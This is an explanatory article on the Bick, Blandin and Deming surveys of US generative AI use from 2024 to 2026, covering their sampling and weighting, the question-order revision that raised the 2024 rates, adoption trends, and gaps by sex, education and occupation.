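# Follow-up surveys of generative AI use in the United States by Adam Blandin, Alexander Bick and David Deming, 2024 to 2026

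## How does the survey measure AI use, and why were its 2024 figures revised?

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, audio or video in response to prompts. It became a mass-market product in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. Its effect on wages and productivity depends partly on how many people use it, but in early 2024 economists had little systematic evidence on that for the United States. The Real-Time Population Survey (RPS) is an online survey of US adults aged 18 to 64 that has run since 2020. In August 2024, the economists Alexander Bick (Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis), Adam Blandin (Vanderbilt University) and David Deming (Harvard University) added questions on generative AI to it to collect such evidence. They have repeated the questions every quarter since, in November, February, May and August.

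The first results came out that September in *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2024), which reported that 39% of adults used the technology for work, outside work or both. On their project page, Bick, Blandin and Deming (2025) list the Congressional Budget Office, the Federal Reserve governor Lisa Cook and several large newspapers among those who referred to the paper. In October 2025, they replaced the 39% figure with a rate of 45% for late 2024, and traced the difference to the order in which they had asked their questions.

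### Who answers, and who they stand for

Qualtrics, a commercial survey company, runs the RPS using an opt-in panel of about 15 million people who signed up online to take surveys for money. In August 2024 the authors paid Qualtrics $6.90 per completed survey. The respondent received 30 to 50 percent of that, or roughly $2 to $3.50, for a questionnaire that took the median person ten and a half minutes. The price has since fallen to $5.50, according to *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026), a later paper that uses the same survey. About 5,000 people complete each wave. The August 2024 wave had 5,014 responses, after a June pilot with 2,551.

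A panel like this is not a random sample of the country. People who take online surveys may be more comfortable with technology than other people, which would make estimates of technology use too high. Blandin, Bick and Deming use quotas and weights to guard against this.

Qualtrics first uses quotas to aim its invitations, so that respondents roughly match the population by gender, age, race and ethnicity, education, marital status, number of children, household income and region. In the online appendix to *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, Bick, Blandin and Deming compare their August and November 2024 respondents with the Current Population Survey (CPS), the government's monthly household survey of the labor force. People aged 18 to 24 made up 11.7% of the RPS sample and 15.0% of the CPS sample, and people with no more than a high school education made up 32.9% and 37.1%. Unemployed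 people, whom the quotas did not target, were over-represented, at 8.0% against 3.2%.

Weights correct for sample imbalances that remain after the quotas are applied. The RPS copies the CPS questions on demographics and work, word for word where practical, including the long sequence that determines whether a person counts as employed. The researchers collect responses within two weeks, one of which overlaps with the week covered by the CPS. Both surveys therefore define employment the same way, so the researchers can use the much larger CPS as a benchmark.

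Blandin, Bick and Deming weight respondents to match the Current Population Survey (CPS) using an algorithm called raking. It takes one characteristic, such as education, and scales each respondent's weight up or down until the education groups have the same shares as in the CPS. It then does the same for the next characteristic, which slightly disturbs the match on the first, and keeps cycling until all of them match at once. For 2024 they matched 48 statistics with 295 categories in total. Occupation is among them and may be the most important for measuring AI use. Managers were the only occupation group heavily overrepresented in the raw sample, and close to half of them reported using generative AI at work in the August 2024 survey, so the survey would have overstated use without occupation weights.

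Weighting cannot correct for traits that were not measured. A cashier who answers surveys online may differ from one who does not, even if they share an age, a degree and a region. To check for such differences, Bick, Blandin and Deming compare the RPS with the CPS on characteristics the weights do not target, such as weekly earnings and industry, and find a close fit. This is reassuring about the sample in general, but it is weaker evidence about AI use, which is better tested by comparing the results with those of other surveys.

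They also screen for carelessness by excluding anyone who finishes in less than half the median time of a trial run or who will not commit to giving thoughtful and honest answers. Qualtrics staff then remove responses that look suspicious. Bick and colleagues put these at 1 to 3 percent of responses in their February 2025 revision but at around 10 percent in the appendix to the journal article, without explaining the difference.

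### Two questions, three rates

The AI block opens with a definition, under which generative AI "creates text, images, audio, or video in response to prompts". It names ChatGPT, Gemini and Midjourney as examples, because the authors thought some people would know the products better than the category. Employed respondents then answer two yes-or-no questions:

- "Do you use Generative AI for your job?"
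- "Do you use Generative AI outside your job?"

People without a job see a single question, "Do you use Generative AI?"

The wording follows a CPS supplement that, starting in 1984, asked people whether they directly used a computer for their job. This allows generative AI to be compared with the personal computer at a similar point after its introduction. The one departure is that the survey asks about use outside the job, where the CPS asked about computers "at home", because people now carry these tools on their phones and many do their paid work at home.

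These answers give three rates. The work adoption rate is the share of employed adults who answer yes to the first question. The rate of use outside work is the share of all adults who answer yes to the second question or its single-question equivalent. The overall adoption rate is the share of all adults who answer yes to any of these questions.

As first published, the August 2024 figures were 28.0% for use at work, 32.7% for use outside work and 39.4% overall. The work rate is based on 3,216 employed respondents and the other two on all 4,682 respondents, so it must be converted to a share of all adults before it can be added to or subtracted from them. Employed people made up 74.2% of adults aged 18 to 64 in that month's CPS, so 28.0% of workers is about 21% of adults. Subtracting the rate of use outside work from the overall rate gives the 6.7% of adults who used generative AI only for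 their job. That leaves about 14% who used it both for work and outside it, and about 19% who used it only outside work.

The wording "Do you use" also sets no time limit, so the rates include occasional users. In the same first-published results, 32.0% of adults had used generative AI in the previous week, so nearly a fifth of those who said they used it had not done so that week. For work, the weekly figure was 24.2%, compared with an adoption rate of 28.0%. The two measures are easy to confuse because the papers' abstracts give the weekly figure for work and the any-use figure for the whole population.

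Someone whose e-mail program finishes their sentences may not think of that as generative AI, and so may answer no when asked if they use it. Bick and colleagues therefore treat their estimates as a lower bound.

### Six versions of one paper

*The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* went through five working-paper versions before *Management Science* published it in 2026. The first version, from September 2024, used only the August wave. The January, February, June and October 2025 versions and the published article combine the August and November waves to give figures for late 2024.

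| Version | Adults using generative AI | Workers using it for work in the previous week | Workers using it every workday |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 (August wave only) | 39% | more than 24% | nearly one in nine |
| January 2025 | nearly 40% | 23% | 9% |
| February 2025 | nearly 40% | 23% | 9% |
| June 2025 | nearly 40% | 23% | 9% |
| October 2025 | 45% | 27% | 10% |
| *Management Science*, 2026 | 45% | 27% | 10% |

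Weekly work use drops slightly between the first two rows because the researchers added the November respondents, who reported somewhat less use at work, not because they corrected the earlier figure. The change between June and October 2025 comes from a change in method, since every row after the first describes the same two waves of interviews.

At the same point, the authors also raised the abstract's estimate of the share of work hours that involve generative AI from 1–5% to 1–7%. Their estimate of the time it saves stayed at 1.4% of all work hours.

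The old figure remained in use for months after the June draft. The St. Louis Fed's *Generative AI, Productivity and the Future of Work* (2025), an article based on an interview with Bick, still put AI use in August 2024 at nearly 40% on October 8. The revised paper is dated October 27.

### What the first question did to the second

The St. Louis Fed publicly explains the revision in a single line. A notice at the top of its older post, *The Impact of Generative AI on Work Productivity* (2025), directs readers to a newer post for revised 2024 results "because of a change in the sequencing of survey questions". The authors give the full account in the online appendix to the journal article.

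Until August 2025, respondents read the definition and then said whether they had heard of generative AI before the survey. Those who said no skipped the rest of the block, including the questions about use, and Bick and colleagues counted them as non-users. The February 2025 version reported that 25.5% of respondents had said no.

In August 2025, Bick, Blandin and Deming tested the screening question with a randomized experiment. One group of respondents got the old order, which first asked whether they had heard of generative AI. The other group went directly to the questions about use, and only those who said they did not use generative AI were asked why, with "had not heard of it" as one possible reason. The measured share of people who had heard of generative AI was 79.6% under the old order and 88.4% under the new one. Because respondents were assigned to the groups at random, this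 gap of nearly nine percentage points must come almost entirely from the questionnaire.

Among respondents who had heard of generative AI, about the same share reported using it in both groups. The old question order had therefore missed both users and non-users. If it had missed only non-users, the adoption rate would not have changed. Bick and colleagues conclude that the opening question biased the reported usage rates downward.

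Some people who use ChatGPT said they had not heard of generative AI, seconds after reading a definition that mentions ChatGPT. The authors suggest that some respondents may have guessed that answering no would spare them further questions. This is plausible for people earning two or three dollars a survey, though the experiment did not test it. If so, the new question order has reduced the temptation but not removed it, because respondents who deny using generative AI still avoid the questions on products, days and hours. This is another reason to treat the revised rates as lower bounds.

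The authors could not re-interview the 2024 respondents, so they kept the answers and changed how much each respondent counts. Using the August 2025 wave, they calculated how much more weight users in the old-order group needed, relative to non-users, for that group's usage rates to match the new-order group's. They did this by gender, age, education and employment status, and for use at work and at home. They then applied the same adjustment to everyone in the 2024 waves, all of whom had answered in the old order. To raise the overall August 2024 rate from 39.4% to the revised 44.6%, each user has to count, on average, about 1.24 times as much as a non-user.

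The revised August 2024 rates are now the first values in three data series that Blandin, Bick and Deming publish through FRED, the St. Louis Fed's online database: *Adoption Rate Overall* (2026), *Adoption Rate for Work* (2026) and *Adoption Rate Outside of Work* (2026). FRED dates each wave by the first day of its quarter, so the August 2024 wave appears as July 1, 2024.

| August 2024 | Share of | First published | Revised |
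|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | all adults 18–64 | 39.4% | 44.6% |
| For work | employed adults 18–64 | 28.0% | 33.3% |
| Outside work | all adults 18–64 | 32.7% | 36.0% |

The bias is almost certainly real, because a nine-point gap between two randomized groups in a wave of this size is far beyond chance. Its exact size is less certain, especially for use at work. If the old order reduced measured use in the same proportion as measured awareness, every 2024 rate should rise by the ratio of 88.4 to 79.6, or about 11%. That would put use outside work at 36.3% and overall use at 43.8%, both close to the revised figures. But it would put use at work at only 31.1%, about two points below the revised 33.3%. Some of the difference may be noise. If the two groups were of equal size, the margin of error on the difference between their work adoption rates would be about three points either way. Some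 may also come from other changes in processing, because the August 2024 sample grew from 4,682 people to 4,704 between the versions.

The correction also assumes that the old order distorted the results as much in 2024 as in August 2025, when Bick, Blandin and Deming measured its effect. Their evidence is that awareness under the old order barely changed, from 79.4% in August 2024 to 79.6% in the old-order group a year later. This argument is reasonable, but the February 2025 version put August 2024 awareness at 74.5%, about five points lower, and they do not explain the difference. If the lower figure were right, awareness under the old order would have risen over the year, and a correction measured in 2025 would be less reliable for 2024.

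The authors adjusted both the August 2024 wave and the half of the August 2025 wave that used the old question order. An error in the size of the correction would therefore push both estimates in the same direction and do limited harm to the comparison between them. It would matter more in comparisons with later waves, which need no correction because respondents go straight from the definition to the questions about use. The February and May 2025 waves also predate the new order. Their place in the published series suggests that the authors adjusted them in the same way, although the appendix describes the adjustment only for 2024 and August 2025.

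### A rise of 10 points that can look like 15

The original figures are still in circulation, and comparing them with later ones overstates the growth in AI use. Comparing the original paper's 39.4% with the overall rate of 54.5% for August 2025 gives an apparent rise of 15 percentage points in a year. The 39.4% comes from the old question order and is uncorrected, while the 54.5% includes the correction. In the revised series, the rate rose 10 points, from 44.6% to 54.5%, which is the increase that *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2025) reports. The remaining third of the apparent rise is due to the questionnaire.

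Mixing the original and revised figures distorts the trend even more for use at work. Comparing the original 28.0% for 2024 with August 2025's 37.4% suggests a rise of more than 9 points, but the revised series shows a rise of 4, less than half as much.

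## Did growth at work and outside work slow or continue?

In November 2025, Bick and colleagues announced that overall use had risen 10 percentage points in the year to August 2025. The public tracker they opened at the same time shows no slowdown since. In May 2026, the latest wave on FRED as of its August 4 update, the overall adoption rate was 61.8%, again 10 points higher than a year earlier.

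| Wave | FRED date | Overall (all adults) | For work (employed adults) | Outside work (all adults) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | July 1, 2024 | 44.6% | 33.3% | 36.0% |
| November 2024 | October 1, 2024 | 46.3% | 31.0% | 39.3% |
| February 2025 | January 1, 2025 | 48.0% | 32.7% | 41.9% |
| May 2025 | April 1, 2025 | 51.9% | 35.1% | 45.9% |
| August 2025 | July 1, 2025 | 54.5% | 37.4% | 48.6% |
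| November 2025 | October 1, 2025 | 55.9% | 40.7% | 49.7% |
| February 2026 | January 1, 2026 | 57.9% | 43.4% | 51.3% |
| May 2026 | April 1, 2026 | 61.8% | 45.2% | 54.8% |

All 2024 figures here are the revised ones. The differences below come from unrounded rates, so a few are a tenth of a point away from what the table gives.

### Ten points a year, by two routes

Eight waves allow four comparisons of a wave with the one a year earlier.

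| Twelve months to | Overall | For work | Outside work |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | +9.9 | +4.1 | +12.6 |
| November 2025 | +9.6 | +9.7 | +10.4 |
| February 2026 | +9.9 | +10.7 | +9.4 |
| May 2026 | +9.9 | +10.1 | +8.9 |

The overall column barely changes. Use outside work grew three times as fast as use at work in the first year, but in the twelve months to May 2026, use at work grew slightly faster than use outside work.

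Growth in generative AI use outside work has slowed from 12.6 percentage points a year to 8.9. With about 5,000 respondents per wave, sampling error alone could produce a difference of up to about 2.8 points between the two annual changes, and somewhat more after weighting. The observed difference is 3.7 points, so the slowdown is probably real. It is also modest. At 8.9 points a year, the share of adults using generative AI outside work would still rise by 25 points in under three years.

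The two rates overlap because many people use generative AI both for work and outside it. If employed people remained 74.2% of adults, as in August 2024, the table implies that the share of adults who use it in both settings rose from about 16% that month to 22% a year later and 27% in May 2026. The share who use it only outside work rose from 20% to 27% in the first year, and then only to 28%. So people who use it only outside work supplied most of the growth in the first year, and people who use it in both settings have supplied most of the growth since.

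One explanation is that people learn the tools at home and then take them to work. In a September 2026 column, Bick and colleagues similarly suggest that learning to use AI takes effort, and that workers who have made that effort either at work or outside it are more likely to use AI in the other setting too. The adoption rates are consistent with this but don't establish where any one person started.

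### The late-2024 dip

Work use fell from 33.3% in August 2024 to 31.0% that November, the only fall in any of the three series. Later growth therefore looks faster when measured from November than from August. Work use rose 4.1 points from August 2024 to August 2025 but 9.7 points from November 2024 to November 2025, although the two periods share nine months.

The 2.26-point fall from August to November is just outside the 95% margin of error, if the surveys are treated as simple random samples. Bick and colleagues report in their appendix that the August rate is based on 3,238 employed respondents and the November rate on 3,697. The standard error of a share *p* among *n* people is the square root of *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*, which gives 0.83 points for August, 0.76 for November and 1.12 for the difference between them. The 95% margin is 1.96 times the standard error of the difference, or 2.2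 points either way, and the fall exceeds it by less than a tenth of a point.

That calculation ignores the weights. Counting some respondents more than others makes an estimate less precise than the sample size implies. A common approximation multiplies the variance by one plus the squared ratio of the weights' standard deviation to their mean. If the variance increased by just over 5%, the fall would be within the margin of error. A 50% increase, which is not unusual for a heavily weighted online sample, would widen the margin to 2.7 points. Matching respondents to the CPS by occupation narrows the margin slightly, since occupation predicts AI use, but hardly enough to keep the fall outside it. The formula also assumes random sampling, which an opt-in panel does not provide.

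The neighboring waves also suggest that the low November 2024 reading is noise. A smaller pilot in June 2024, with 1,573 employed respondents, gives a revised work rate of 32.9%. The rates for June, August and November 2024 and February 2025 are then 32.9%, 33.3%, 31.0% and 32.7%, which looks roughly flat apart from November. In February 2025, Blandin, Bick and Deming described usage between August and November as "fairly stable" on the St. Louis Fed blog. Averaging the August and November waves in each year, which dilutes the low reading, gives a rise of 6.9 percentage points from 2024 to 2025.

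After February 2025, work use rose in every wave, by an average of 2.5 points a quarter. The largest rise was 3.4 points, in November 2025. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff note (Allen 2026), identified that quarter as the strongest. The next two rises were smaller, at 2.7 and 1.8 points, but the difference is well within sampling error, so it is not evidence of a slowdown.

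Growth at work since the early surveys has also been faster than the table implies if the correction for question order raised the early work rates too much, and slower if it raised them too little.

### Two jumps in May

The overall rate rose most in the May 2025 and May 2026 waves, by 3.9 points each time. It rose by no more than 2.7 points in any other wave. This pattern comes from use outside work, which rose 4.0 and 3.5 points in those two waves, and it does not appear in use at work.

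Bick and colleagues do not seasonally adjust the series, so it still includes any patterns that recur at the same time each year. There may be one here, and students finishing coursework in spring are an obvious possible cause, but two Mays are too few to tell a seasonal pattern from a coincidence.

This possibility is a good reason to compare a wave with the same month a year earlier. Use outside work rose by only 2.7 points in the six months to February 2026, which might have suggested that it was leveling off, and then by another 3.5 points in the next three months.

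### More users, about as much use per user

Follow-up questions separate regular users, at least roughly, from the occasional ones that the adoption rates include.

The share of workers who had used generative AI for their job in the previous week grew from 28.2% in August 2024 to 39.2% in May 2026, according to the FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*. These weekly users went from 85% to 87% of all work users over the same period, so the new users are not mostly people who rarely use it.

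Daily use is harder to track. According to the appendix, 12.1% of workers used generative AI every workday in August 2024 and 9.1% did in November. Between those surveys, Bick, Blandin and Deming replaced a single answer for "at least one day" with separate answers for one day and for several. Some people who had rounded up to "every day" in August may have chosen the new middle option in November.

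To estimate the share of work hours that involve generative AI, Bick, Blandin and Deming combine two survey answers, which are the number of workdays on which respondents used it in the previous week and how long they actively used it on those days. Respondents chose a range for each. Someone who worked five eight-hour days, used AI on more than one but not all of them, and chose "between 15 minutes and 1 hour" could have used it for anywhere from half an hour to four hours, or 1.25% to 10% of their work hours. *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Work Hours Assisted* uses the midpoint of the lower and upper bounds and counts non-users as zero.

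The FRED Blog's midpoint estimate of the share of work hours that all workers spent using generative AI rose from 4.1% to 6.3%. The true level could be well above or below the midpoint. *Generative AI in the Labor Market* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2025) pools the February, May and August 2025 waves and puts the bounds at 2.0% and 8.1%. The trend is more reliable than the level because the response brackets stayed the same.

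Most of the rise in hours assisted came from additional users, although the blog post attributes it partly to heavier use by existing users. The share of hours assisted rose by about half, and the share of workers using generative AI in a given week rose by nearly half, from 26.4% in November 2024 to 39.2%. Dividing the first share by the second gives about 16% of a weekly user's hours on both dates. The post's starting value for hours may be from early 2025 instead of late 2024, as it is for time savings. In that case use per user rose somewhat more, but additional users still account for most of the increase.

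The average could stay the same even if experienced people were using generative AI more deeply. Bick and colleagues found that workers who have used it for at least six months use it for more of their tasks than newer users do, so a steady inflow of beginners would pull the average down.

### Time savings are a worker's estimate

Since November 2024, the survey has also asked about time saved. It reminds workers who used generative AI in the previous week how many hours they worked, then asks them to imagine that week without it and say how many "additional hours of work" they would have needed to get the same amount done. The six answer options range from less than one additional hour to more than four.

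Workers saved an average of 1.4% of their work hours in November 2024, counting non-users as zero. In the following waves, the average was 1.6%, 1.8%, 1.7%, 2.0%, 2.2% and 2.2%, according to Bick, Blandin and Deming, in *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*. The dip in August 2025 was less than a tenth of a point, too small to mean much. As with hours assisted, most of the rise came from growth in the number of users. Savings per weekly user work out to about 5.3% of hours in November 2024 and 5.5% in May 2026, or a little over two hours in a 40-hour week on both dates.

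The answer options may partly explain why this average has hardly moved. The top option is four hours or more, so a programmer whose AI tool did two days' work in an afternoon gives the same answer as someone who saved five hours. The options also don't let anyone report losing time to checking and correcting the output. In November 2024, 20.5% of weekly users already reported saving four hours or more, in results that predate the revision. As the tools improve, the survey will miss more of the time saved above four hours.

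The authors convert the reported hours into a potential gain in output with a standard production model:

*gain in output ≈ labor's share of costs × (hours saved ÷ hours worked, both weighted by wages)*

With the wage weights, an hour saved by a well-paid worker counts as more output than an hour saved by a poorly paid one. The weights raise the November 2024 savings from 1.4% to 2.1% of labor input, because better-paid workers save more. With a labor share of 0.57, the gain is 1.2%. The same data imply that workers are 30% more productive in the hours they spend using generative AI. Bick and colleagues point out that several randomized experiments found an average gain of 27%. This makes the workers' answers more believable, though the experiments cover a much narrower range of work than the survey.

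But the 1.2% gain in output assumes that workers spend every saved hour producing more of the same. Nobody measured their output, and respondents are guessing how long their work would have taken without AI. Some may also spend the saved time on longer breaks. Bick told the St. Louis Fed that this slack will probably not last, because "sooner or later, firms will realize it" and expect more. The estimate can also be too low. Some workers use the tools to do better work in the same time, which the question doesn't measure. And when a firm automates a task completely and lays off the person who did it, the remaining workers have no saved hours to report.

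### Faster than the personal computer?

Bick, Blandin and Deming compare generative AI with the personal computer and the internet by counting years from each technology's first mass-market product. For the personal computer, they start with the IBM PC in August 1981. For the internet, they use April 1995, when the National Science Foundation shut down NSFNET and opened the internet to commercial traffic. For generative AI, they use the release of ChatGPT in November 2022.

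By this count, PCs had reached 20% of adults after three years and 40% after about 12, according to Bick and colleagues' first post on the survey. The internet took about five years to reach 40% and seven to reach 60%. Generative AI passed 60% three and a half years after ChatGPT's release. The comparison slightly overstates how much faster generative AI spread than the internet, because the longer of the two internet series covers people of all ages, including young children and the very old.

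At work the lead was less obvious at first, and the authors' description of it changed:

- The September 2024 abstract compared total use and called generative AI faster than both the PC and the internet.
- The February 2025 abstract separated out work, where adoption had been "as fast as" the PC. The old question order gave 27% of workers after two years, against 25% for computers after three. Outside work the gap was 34% to 5%.
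- In October 2025 Bick and colleagues raised the 2024 rates but kept "as fast as".
- In the 2026 journal article, Bick and colleagues changed it to "faster than".

The last two abstracts give identical adoption figures for late 2024, so the stronger wording did not come from new data on that period. The stronger wording fits the revised rates better, since about 32% of workers used generative AI after two years, well ahead of the 25% who used PCs after three. The St. Louis Fed's *New Survey Findings on AI Adoption and Its Effects on Employment* still uses the older wording and describes adoption as being as rapid as that of PCs in the 1980s.

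Later waves make generative AI's lead over computers much clearer. In October 1984, when the government first asked about computers, 25% of workers used them. The IBM PC had then been on sale for three years and two months. Generative AI reached the same age around February 2026, when 43.4% of workers used it.

The launch dates are a matter of judgment, and Bick and colleagues chose theirs partly by asking ChatGPT. They mention in a footnote that three popular computers, including the Apple II, went on sale in 1977. Counting from that year would make PC adoption look slower and widen generative AI's lead. An earlier launch date for generative AI would narrow the lead, but only a much earlier one would remove it. Even with a launch in April 2021, 19 months before ChatGPT, the June 2024 pilot would put generative AI at 33% of workers, compared with 25% for computers the same length of time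 after their launch.

Price complicates the comparison more than the dates do. Computers were expensive in the 1980s, so a person or firm that bought one presumably expected a good deal from it. ChatGPT has a free version that runs on equipment people already own, so they can try it with little commitment. Bick, Blandin and Deming therefore caution that similar adoption rates at work need not mean similar benefits.

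## Did the gaps between groups of users change?

Bick, Blandin and Deming published rates of generative AI use at work by sex, age and education for late 2024. The quarterly figures they have released since then split workers by industry and occupation instead, so they don't show whether the 2024 gaps between men and women, or between graduates and other workers, have narrowed.

### Who used AI at work in late 2024

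In the February 2025 version of their paper, Bick and colleagues break down the rate of generative AI adoption at work by group, using data on 6,951 employed people from the August and November 2024 waves. They compare the results with the shares of workers who used a computer for their job in 1984.

| Workers | Generative AI, late 2024 (as first published) | Computers, 1984 |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 29.1% | 21.6% |
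| Women | 23.5% | 29.6% |
| No bachelor's degree | 18.1% | 20.2% |
| Bachelor's degree | 36.2% | 42.5% |
| Graduate degree | 41.1% | 42.3% |
| Aged 18–29 | 28.7% | 24.8% |
| Aged 30–39 | 31.0% | 29.5% |
| Aged 40–49 | 30.5% | 24.6% |
| Aged 50–64 | 17.5% | 19.4% |

Workers with a degree were about twice as likely to use AI as workers without one, much as they had been with computers. Age made little difference before 50 but a large difference after. Only the pattern by sex reversed, with men more likely to use AI. Women had been more likely to use computers in 1984 because secretaries and other administrative staff, most of them women, took up computers early.

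The text of the February version gives men a 7.5-point lead over women in AI use, but the rates in its chart, 29.1% for men and 23.5% for women, differ by 5.6 points. The chart is almost certainly right, because women made up 47.3% of employed people, and with that share the two rates average out at the 26.5% that the same version gives for all workers. The 7.5 seems to come from subtracting the wrong pair of numbers, since it is exactly the difference between men's AI use in 2024 and men's computer use in 1984. The text also gives women a 6-point lead in computer use, while the chart shows 8 points, and the same mistake with women's rates would produce the 6.

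All the AI rates in the table predate the revision, which raised the rate of AI use at work for these two waves from 26.5% to about 32%. Because Bick and colleagues corrected each sex, age and education group separately, the gaps may also have changed. If every group's rate had risen in the same proportion, men's lead over women would be 6.8 points instead of 5.6. When they rewrote the abstract in October 2025, they restated only the national rates and dropped a sentence about how closely AI use matched computer use by education and occupation.

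### Later evidence on sex, age and education

FRED now has 137 series from the survey. The St. Louis Fed's *FRED Adds Data About the Adoption of Generative Artificial Intelligence* lists breakdowns by industry and occupation, and Bick and colleagues describe the same two breakdowns on their tracker.

The closest later figures come from a separate survey of the United States and six European countries. *Mind the Gap* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) pools interviews from mid-2025 and early 2026. On average across the seven countries, university graduates were 25 percentage points more likely than other workers to use AI for their job. Workers aged 45 or younger were 14 points more likely than older ones, and men were 4 points more likely than women. Men were still ahead in the United States, as they were in every other country except Germany.

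The 5.6-point and 4-point figures don't show that the gap narrowed, because the second is an average of seven countries and comes from a different online panel, which included only people up to age 67 who had worked in the previous week. Even with identical methods, small changes would be hard to detect. The margin of error on the 5.6-point gap is about two points either way before weighting, and a gap measured again in two later waves would have to differ by about three points to stand out from sampling error.

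Evidence from outside the survey is mixed. The *AI Adoption Report* (2025) from NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago, compares its polls of 1,245 US adults in April 2025 and 1,121 that August. Personal use of AI rose 13 points among women, to about 56%, and 8 points among men, to about 63%. (The report uses "percent", but the increases roughly match its totals only if read as percentage points.) Use at work rose 5 points for both sexes.

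Each poll included roughly 600 men and 600 women, so the margin of error on the difference between those two rises in personal use is about eight points, which is larger than the five-point difference itself. For work use, NORC reports a rise of nine points among all respondents, which is hard to reconcile with a rise of five points for each sex.

In February 2026, Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 US adults and found men and women equally likely to use chatbots such as ChatGPT. That result covers any use by any adult, so men could still be more likely to use chatbots at work. *A 22% Gender Gap In AI Use That Is Barely Budging* (Ethier, 2026) reports that Harvard Business School researchers combined 76 sources from more than 100 countries and found that 47.8% of men and 39.3% of women used generative AI, with little sign that the gap was closing by itself.

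### Large gaps between occupations, smaller ones among users

AI use among workers differs more by occupation than by sex or age. Bick and colleagues pool the February, May and August 2025 waves to get enough people in each group, and also estimate the share of working time that AI users spend using it.

| Occupation group | Workers using AI for their job | Share of users' work hours spent using AI |
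|---|---|---|
| Personal services | 19.1% | 13.1% |
| Office and administration | 26.7% | 17.8% |
| Blue collar | 27.6% | 13.3% |
| Health practitioners | 30.2% | 11.0% |
| Sales | 31.4% | 14.5% |
| Architecture, engineering and science | 40.6% | 9.3% |
| Business and finance | 42.3% | 10.8% |
| Legal and social services | 42.5% | 13.4% |
| Education | 43.0% | 12.0% |
| Management | 54.1% | 16.9% |
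| Design, media and entertainment | 55.3% | 16.6% |
| Computing and mathematics | 63.4% | 16.9% |

The adoption rate in computing and mathematics is more than three times the rate in personal services. Among users, the share of hours spent using AI varies much less between occupations, and it is highest in office and administrative work, where few people use AI.

Office work may also help explain why women led with computers but trail with AI. The occupations that put women ahead in computer use in 1984 are now near the bottom in AI use. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick and colleagues find that 7.6% of receptionists and 16.8% of medical secretaries use AI for their job. The expected rates are 54% and 61%, based on "exposure scores" that other researchers built by judging how much of each occupation's work AI could speed up. Bick and colleagues suggest that confidentiality rules,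 standardized procedures and weak incentives keep usage low.

Managers' use of generative AI showed little sign of change in the survey's first year. Their revised rate in the FRED series by Bick and colleagues was 55.9% in August 2024, slightly above the 54.1% average for the three 2025 waves. This is weak evidence that managers' use had stopped growing, because the estimate for one occupation in a single wave is noisy.

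### A gap in points and a gap in proportion

By November 2025, 63% of workers in finance and 62% in professional services used generative AI for their jobs, according to Allen. Of the five industries in Allen's note, manufacturing had the fastest growth in use, at 58% in a year. Whether manufacturing was catching up with finance and professional services depends on how one measures the gap.

The share of workers using AI rose 58% in manufacturing, from about 25% to 39.5%, and around 30% in finance, from about 48.5% to 63%. Both increases were about 14.5 percentage points, so the gap between the two industries stayed at about 23.5 points. But finance workers went from being 1.9 times as likely as manufacturing workers to use AI to being 1.6 times as likely. The same can happen with the gap between men and women, so a claim that a gap has narrowed is unclear unless the measure is specified.

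Industry figures also rest on small samples. In Bick and colleagues' FRED series for the information industry, which includes publishing, broadcasting and telecommunications, the estimated share of workers using generative AI at work fell from 64.7% in August 2024 to 56.6% three months later. The drop is unlikely to mean that one in eight of the industry's AI users stopped using it. The industry employs roughly 2% of US workers, which would be about 65 people in each wave, and a rate from a sample that size has a margin of error of about 12 points either way.

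Manufacturing is larger, at about a tenth of workers, so the margin of error on its annual change is closer to seven points. Its 14.5-point rise is too big to be noise, but its lead over the 9.7-point national rise could be noise. Both rises start from the unusually low November 2024 wave.

### "Widespread but shallow"

The researchers already asked in 2024 what kinds of task people used AI for at work. In August 2025, they began asking about tasks specific to each person's occupation. Respondents type in their occupation and then see its ten most important tasks according to O*NET, an occupational database that the Labor Department sponsors. They select the tasks they perform, 4.7 on average, and those who use AI at work mark the ones it regularly helps with. By May 2026, Bick, Blandin, Deming and Tyler Schumacher had answers from nearly 14,000 workers over four waves.

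They call adoption "widespread but shallow". More than 80% of occupations have adoption rates above 20%, but only about 40% have rates above 50%. Rates are lower for individual tasks, with more than 40% of tasks above 20% and fewer than 3% above 50%. The highest is 61.3%, for reading documents to gather technical information. In the occupations where nearly everyone uses AI, people use it for different parts of the job.

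Some of the more surprising occupation rates may be imprecise, because Bick and colleagues' tables include any occupation with at least 20 respondents. They report a rate of 60.7% for construction equipment operators, for example. With only 20 respondents, the margin of error on that rate would be about 21 points either way.

Knowing someone's occupation doesn't go far in predicting whether they use AI. It accounts for less than 18% of the variation among workers. The authors then looked at each task a worker performs and asked what predicts whether that worker uses AI for it:

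- The task itself accounts for 11.2% of the variation.
- The task together with the worker's education, race, sex and age accounts for 12.7%.
- The task together with a separate effect for each individual worker accounts for 44.0%.

Some people use AI across much of their work while others doing the same tasks don't, and demographic traits explain little of that difference.

### Why this does not show that demographic gaps have closed

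A large gap between groups can account for very little of the variation between individuals. In the 2024 figures as first published, about 38% of workers with a degree used AI at work, compared with 18% of those without one. Despite this 20-point gap, education accounted for only about 5% of the variation among workers, because most graduates did not use AI and some non-graduates did. Gender accounted for 0.4%, with men 5.6 points ahead of women. Demographics could explain just as little in 2026 even if the gaps were as wide as before.

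The task comparison also leaves out part of those gaps because it compares people who do the same task. This removes any difference that comes from graduates and non-graduates, or men and women, doing different work. The estimate pools all four waves, so it is an average over the period and can't show whether the gaps changed.

Experience with AI appears to matter more. Workers who had already used generative AI six months earlier now use it for 0.43 more tasks than newer users, after Bick and colleagues adjust for occupation, age, sex and the number of tasks each worker performs. That is about 9% of the average worker's 4.7 tasks. People may learn how to use AI on one task and then find it easier to apply to the next. Or early users may have been keener on the technology and would have used it for more tasks anyway.

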